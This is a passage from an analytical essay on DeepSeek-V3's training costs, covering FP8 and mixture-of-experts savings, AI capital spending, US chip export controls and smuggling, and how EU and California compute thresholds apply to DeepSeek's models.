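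| V3's design, same chips, *FP8-Flow-MoE* recipe | 1.01–1.16× | $5.4–6.2 million |
| 1.5B and 7B models | 1.07–1.28× | $5.7–6.8 million |
| Domyn's 355B model, H100s | 1.15× | $6.1 million |
| V3's design, Nvidia's newer GB200 chips | 1.22× | $6.5 million |
| Theoretical maximum | 2× | $10.7 million |

Domyn's result and the best result from the small models suggest that FP8 saved DeepSeek between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. Doing as many operations per token as Llama at V3's speed would have cost about $52 million, so the mixture-of-experts design matters far more to the $5.6 million figure than FP8 does. FP8's net benefit may be smaller still, since making up for any lost accuracy could take up to about 17 percent more compute.

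FP8 falls far short of doubling the speed partly because the software has to convert numbers into FP8 before matrix multiplications and back afterward. Wang, Su and colleagues count up to 12 such conversions in one forward and backward pass through an expert layer, based on DeepSeek's published descriptions. In their tests, the standard recipe, which used FP8 only inside the experts' multiplications, sometimes ran slower than plain BF16. Their own recipe reduced the conversions to two and was faster than BF16 in every test where BF16 fitted in memory. The margin was largest when they spread the experts over the most chips.

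These numbers may well understate what FP8 did for DeepSeek. In Nvidia's H100 tests, communication between experts would have taken nearly half of each training step with the standard software. Overlapping it with computation requires extra memory, and the Megatron Core engineers say they had enough only because FP8 had halved the memory used by activations. FP8 also halves the data sent to the experts, which helps more over the H800's slower links. A BF16 run on DeepSeek's cluster might therefore have lost more than the multiplication speed. The size of that extra loss is unknown, but it would have to be very large to rival the saving from sparsity.

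Sparsity does not fully explain DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. Using fewer parameters per token makes training cheaper but usually produces a worse model, yet DeepSeek-V3 still beat Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks. Interconnects credits several changes, including more compact attention, training the model to predict several tokens ahead, and FP8, and says it is debatable which mattered most. Patel and colleagues write that leading American labs had already used FP8 for some time. If so, FP8 helped DeepSeek keep up with those labs but did not put it ahead of them.

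### Choosing a fair comparison

Llama 3.1 405B became the usual comparison for V3 partly because Meta had published its GPU-hours. This comparison also makes DeepSeek look most efficient, since it sets a very large dense model against a sparse one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Qwen-72B, a smaller dense model from Alibaba, needs 394 billion FLOP per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. That comparison understates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 is the stronger model. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributes the difference to V3's better algorithms and perhaps better data.

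What people wanted to know in January 2025 was how V3 compared with the best closed models, final run against final run. Amodei supplied one number, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 4 to 9 times cheaper. Amodei then worked out what the ordinary trend would predict:

- Costs fall about 4× a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then cost a third or a quarter as much.
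- V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei put at a further factor of two in cost.
- Together, these make a model about 8 times cheaper unsurprising.

The reasoning is sound, but nearly every input is a judgment by Amodei, who heads a competing company. The result depends most on the annual rate of improvement. Amodei also cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, from a team he led, which counted better algorithms but not better hardware or engineering. At that rate, the same calculation predicts a model about 3.4 times cheaper, and V3 looks ahead of the trend.

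Research on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a given capability, narrows this down only a little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that better algorithms improved compute efficiency more than 10,000-fold in ten years. At that rate, which averages at least 2.5× a year, V3 would be about 5 times cheaper than Sonnet, within the range above. On this evidence, V3 was on the trend or moderately ahead of it.

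The same paper gives a reason to distrust any single rate. Some of the biggest improvements save more compute in larger training runs. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which underlie today's language models. Another was the discovery that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Progress from such improvements can look exponential when measured against one older algorithm and zero when measured against another. Llama 405B and Qwen-72B show on a small scale how much the choice of baseline matters. Because the savings grow with scale, a laboratory with little compute may also not get the full benefit of a technique that works well in a run the size of V3's.

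*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly efficiency gains from benchmark scores. It assumes the same rate at every scale because there is too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster for large runs. It also leaves out distilled models, which learn from the output of other models, because their final training runs do not include the compute behind that output. This affects V3, because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from an early R1-series model. The missing cost may be small, given R1's later price. It would be larger if Patel and colleagues are right that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, since part of V3's ability would then come from training that OpenAI paid for.

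### Cheaper training and total spending

The investors who sold Nvidia shares expected companies to buy fewer chips if models needed less computing. Amodei called the fall "baffling." If a new technique halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, a company could keep the savings, but a smarter model is worth so much more that the company will usually spend the same budget, or a bigger one, to build it. Patel and colleagues mention the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. They thought the idea was overused but closer to the truth than talk of a chip glut, and they reported that demand for the new models was already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

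Spending has since risen, as Amodei expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 ("Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%", Tom's Hardware, 2026). The 2026 plans listed in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (Fortune, October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for the same four companies.

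These totals refute the prediction that cheap training would soon shrink the market for chips. They are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, which requires that efficiency caused the growth, because the companies might have spent as much if DeepSeek had published nothing. Capital budgets also cover buildings, power equipment and the chips used to answer users' questions, so they don't show how much was spent on training. Companies can also build more capacity than demand requires for a while, so high spending in 2026 does not prove that every chip was needed.

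## What followed for export controls and compute thresholds

Cheap training did not shrink the market for chips, but it could still have undermined the American policy of keeping the best chips out of China. DeepSeek had built a strong model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. Some critics concluded that the controls had failed because they had not stopped DeepSeek. Others thought the controls had backfired because Chinese engineers, short of chips, had learned to use them more efficiently.

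Caiwei Chen argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that the sanctions seemed to be pushing startups like DeepSeek toward efficiency and collaboration. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" that May and said they had spurred Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars in sales if the government dropped them, but others doubted the controls too. CyberScoop reported that experts who had once expected them to secure American dominance were reconsidering.

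### The defense of the controls

Amodei defended the controls in the same essay where he accepted the $6 million figure. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim also defended them in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS did so in *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to the House science committee. Allen saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had made huge numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

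According to Allen, when the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips to cope with manufacturing defects, and can switch parts off after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and had a legal product almost at once. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In roughly the year between the October 2022 controls and that response, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China.

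On this account, V3 is evidence against one badly drafted rule. Lin and Heim argue that if the rule had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. At that speed, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year on the same number of chips. The delay might have been shorter, since V3's training used only 39 percent of its chips' BF16 peak, and a slower chip with fast links would probably have used more of its own.

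The defenders also say that controls take time to work. DeepSeek's parent had bought 10,000 A100s before any restriction, and stockpiled chips keep running for years. This is reasonable, but unless the defenders give a date by which the effects should show, they can explain away almost any result by attributing each good Chinese model to the last gap in the rules.

Supporters of the controls also argue that efficiency makes each chip more useful. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can apply the same published methods to a run ten times as large, or try ten times as many ideas. Amodei expected the most capable systems to need millions of chips, and thought this made the controls more important after DeepSeek than before.

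### Did scarcity shape V3?

The most direct evidence that export controls limited DeepSeek comes from its own engineers. Zhao and colleagues blamed policy and regulation for limiting their cluster to one-eighth of the size their network could support. With eight times as many chips running at the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run of the same length. RAND also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, naming "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

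The engineers do not specify which policies they mean, and their remark is about one cluster. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about 10,000 H800s, V3's cluster used about a fifth of them. A shortage of chips probably did constrain DeepSeek, though perhaps less than the size of the cluster suggests.

Whether scarcity caused V3's innovations depends on the technique. The H800's main handicap for language models was its slow links between GPUs, so a technique that scarcity produced should reduce communication between them.

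- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several chips and makes them exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the H800's limited NVLink speed.
- Each server had eight fast network cards, one per GPU, partly to make up for the slower links inside it.
- Zhao and colleagues present the limit of four servers per token as a response to the H800's links. But on an H100 with the same network cards, the gap between links inside a server and links between servers would be even wider, about nine to one instead of four to one, so the technique would still make sense there.
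- FP8 eased the load on the slow links, but the H100 has the same 8-bit circuits, and Inflection had already used them.

Mixture-of-experts, which produced most of the saving, also appeals to any laboratory that pays for its own computing. The argument that export controls backfired is therefore strongest for the communication software and weak for the techniques that made headlines.

Allen suggests another cause. High-Flyer was a trading firm that ran its own data centers, and such firms had been getting more speed out of hardware long before the export controls. RAND adds that if less compute produced better innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. But scarcity might make a company more efficient without making it the leader. Lin and Heim's better objection is that a shortage of compute also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and therefore how many efficient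 techniques it can discover.

The evidence from DeepSeek's next model is also mixed. *DeepSeek-V4* dropped the limit on how many servers a token could visit, after DeepSeek redesigned how the work was divided. But its engineers still worked hard to tolerate slow links, so some practices learned on the H800 seem to have continued after DeepSeek moved on from that chip. They tested their new communication scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

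### Can efficiency replace chips?

DeepSeek apparently obtained better chips, which it would have had little reason to seek if efficient methods could replace advanced ones. In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of the weights that Chinese companies had released. Selling Blackwell chips to China requires a US license, and nobody has reported one.

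The method works because a model's weights start out as random numbers. A chip generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the original numbers. DePue recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for a match. DeepSeek-V3 matched the H100's chip generation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one with 152.

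Coincidence is unlikely to explain these results. In a search that large, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation, while the strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The match identifies the chip that created the starting weights. Unemployment Labs treats the further conclusion, that DeepSeek also used this kind of chip for training, as a supported but unproven inference. Specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted, could leave the same pattern, though DePue ruled it out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro. The weights cannot show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. They also cannot settle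 the old suspicion that DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on H100s, because an H100 and an H800 leave identical traces.

V4-Pro's pre-training took nearly three times as many operations as V3's and probably ran on better chips. DePue estimates that it needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a range of 750 to 6,000. DeepSeek used its efficiency to build a larger model, as Amodei would have predicted. *DeepSeek-V4* still puts the model's reasoning performance about three to six months behind the best closed models. This weakens the claim that efficiency made chips unnecessary. The gap is also a problem for the controls' defenders, because it is only a few months and restricted chips seem to have helped keep it small.

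### Smuggling, rented chips and Huawei

Chinese companies can get restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

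Nanos and colleagues rely partly on public trade data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Most of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server sent through Malaysia therefore counts as a Chinese import from Taiwan but not as a Taiwanese export to China. The category also includes ordinary servers. Stronger evidence comes from the price of machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. Nanos and colleagues consider that too much for anything but AI servers. Their total still depends on private data that they sell to subscribers. "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony" (PBS News, December 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed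 smuggling was happening.

In 2026, the US loosened export controls on some chips and then tightened controls on renting them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for some chips that the agency had presumed it would refuse, including the H200, a later version of the H100. In November, the government restricted rented chips. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The total is the sum of all the chips' scores on the measure that the chip rules use.

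An H800 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. V3's cluster would have exceeded it, with a score of about 32 million, but 760 H800s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months. A hardware limit therefore permits more capable models each year as methods improve, unless the government lowers it.

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing. Z.AI's next large model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. These forecasts came from anonymous sources, and data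 centers that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to get a license, so the rule had had little effect yet. That same week, Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times as large, which suggests that efficiency can reduce the effects of a compute shortage but not eliminate them.

In the longer term, the controls risk helping Huawei by reserving the Chinese market for it. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors training on domestic chips was a major priority, and that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Allen had warned that moving all of DeepSeek's work from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would probably take years. Deliveries would show that DeepSeek has another supplier, but it would take a leading model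 trained on Huawei's chips to show that they are a workable alternative.

### Compute thresholds

Export controls limit who can buy computing power, while compute thresholds determine which developers have legal duties based on how much computing power they use to train a model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

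BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set a short-lived federal threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and required licenses to export the weights of closed models above it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

The table shows model compute as a share of each of the two remaining thresholds. The V4 figures use the 6-FLOP rule and cover only pre-training.

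| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3–3.7 × 10²⁴ | 33–37% | 3–4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

Sara Hooker argued against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. V3 is a good example because it is far below the EU line but beat Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above it, on many benchmarks. V4-Flash used even less compute than V3, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the V4-Flash base model outperforms the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks.

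RAND estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026. Reasoning models also improve by computing for longer when they answer, which a training threshold does not count.

Heim, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, had made the opposite case with Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call training compute an imperfect measure that works well as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a threshold exempts the many developers who could never afford a large run. Regulators can then look more closely at the remaining models to decide what each one requires.

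The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold, though the developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. V3's efficiency lets it avoid the automatic presumption, but the Act can still cover such models if officials notice them and act.

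V4-Pro shows how much depends on what officials count. Its pre-training comes to

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 3 percent short of the EU line. For V3, DeepSeek's own count was about 13 percent above the 6-FLOP rule. The Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, and DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several subjects before merging their skills into V4. V4-Pro is therefore very probably over 10²⁵ by the law's own definition. No plausible addition would bring it near California's line.

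Whether these thresholds still make sense depends on what legislators want from them. As training becomes more efficient, the thresholds miss more of the models above any fixed level of ability, and lowering them would bring in ever smaller developers. A high threshold still works reasonably well for watching the few companies most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before, because those companies use efficient methods too and still train with the most compute.

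### What 8-bit arithmetic does to each rule

FP8 affects chip rules and training thresholds differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates a chip's total processing performance as

2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Halving the bits doubles the H800's peak speed, so the score stays the same:

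BF16: 2 × 494 × 16 ≈ 15,800

FP8: 2 × 988 × 8 ≈ 15,800

In the rule's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 limit with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's modes give different scores, the highest one counts, so Nvidia could not have brought the H800 under the limit by advertising it as an 8-bit chip.

Training thresholds are not adjusted for bit width. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers," whatever their width. At theoretical peak speed, V3's 2,048 chips would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 57 days using BF16 and 29 days using FP8. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, they would take about 147 days to reach it and about four years to reach 10²⁶. If FP8 sped up the run by 15 percent, as it did for Domyn, a BF16 run would have taken about 169 days to reach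 the EU threshold.

FP8 lets a developer reach the threshold sooner and at lower cost, but it does not bring a given model under the threshold, because it does not reduce the number of operations in training. Techniques that do reduce that number, above all mixture-of-experts, weaken the thresholds. Integer arithmetic might be a loophole in Europe, since the EU AI Act's threshold, read literally, counts only floating-point operations. California's law also counts integer operations.
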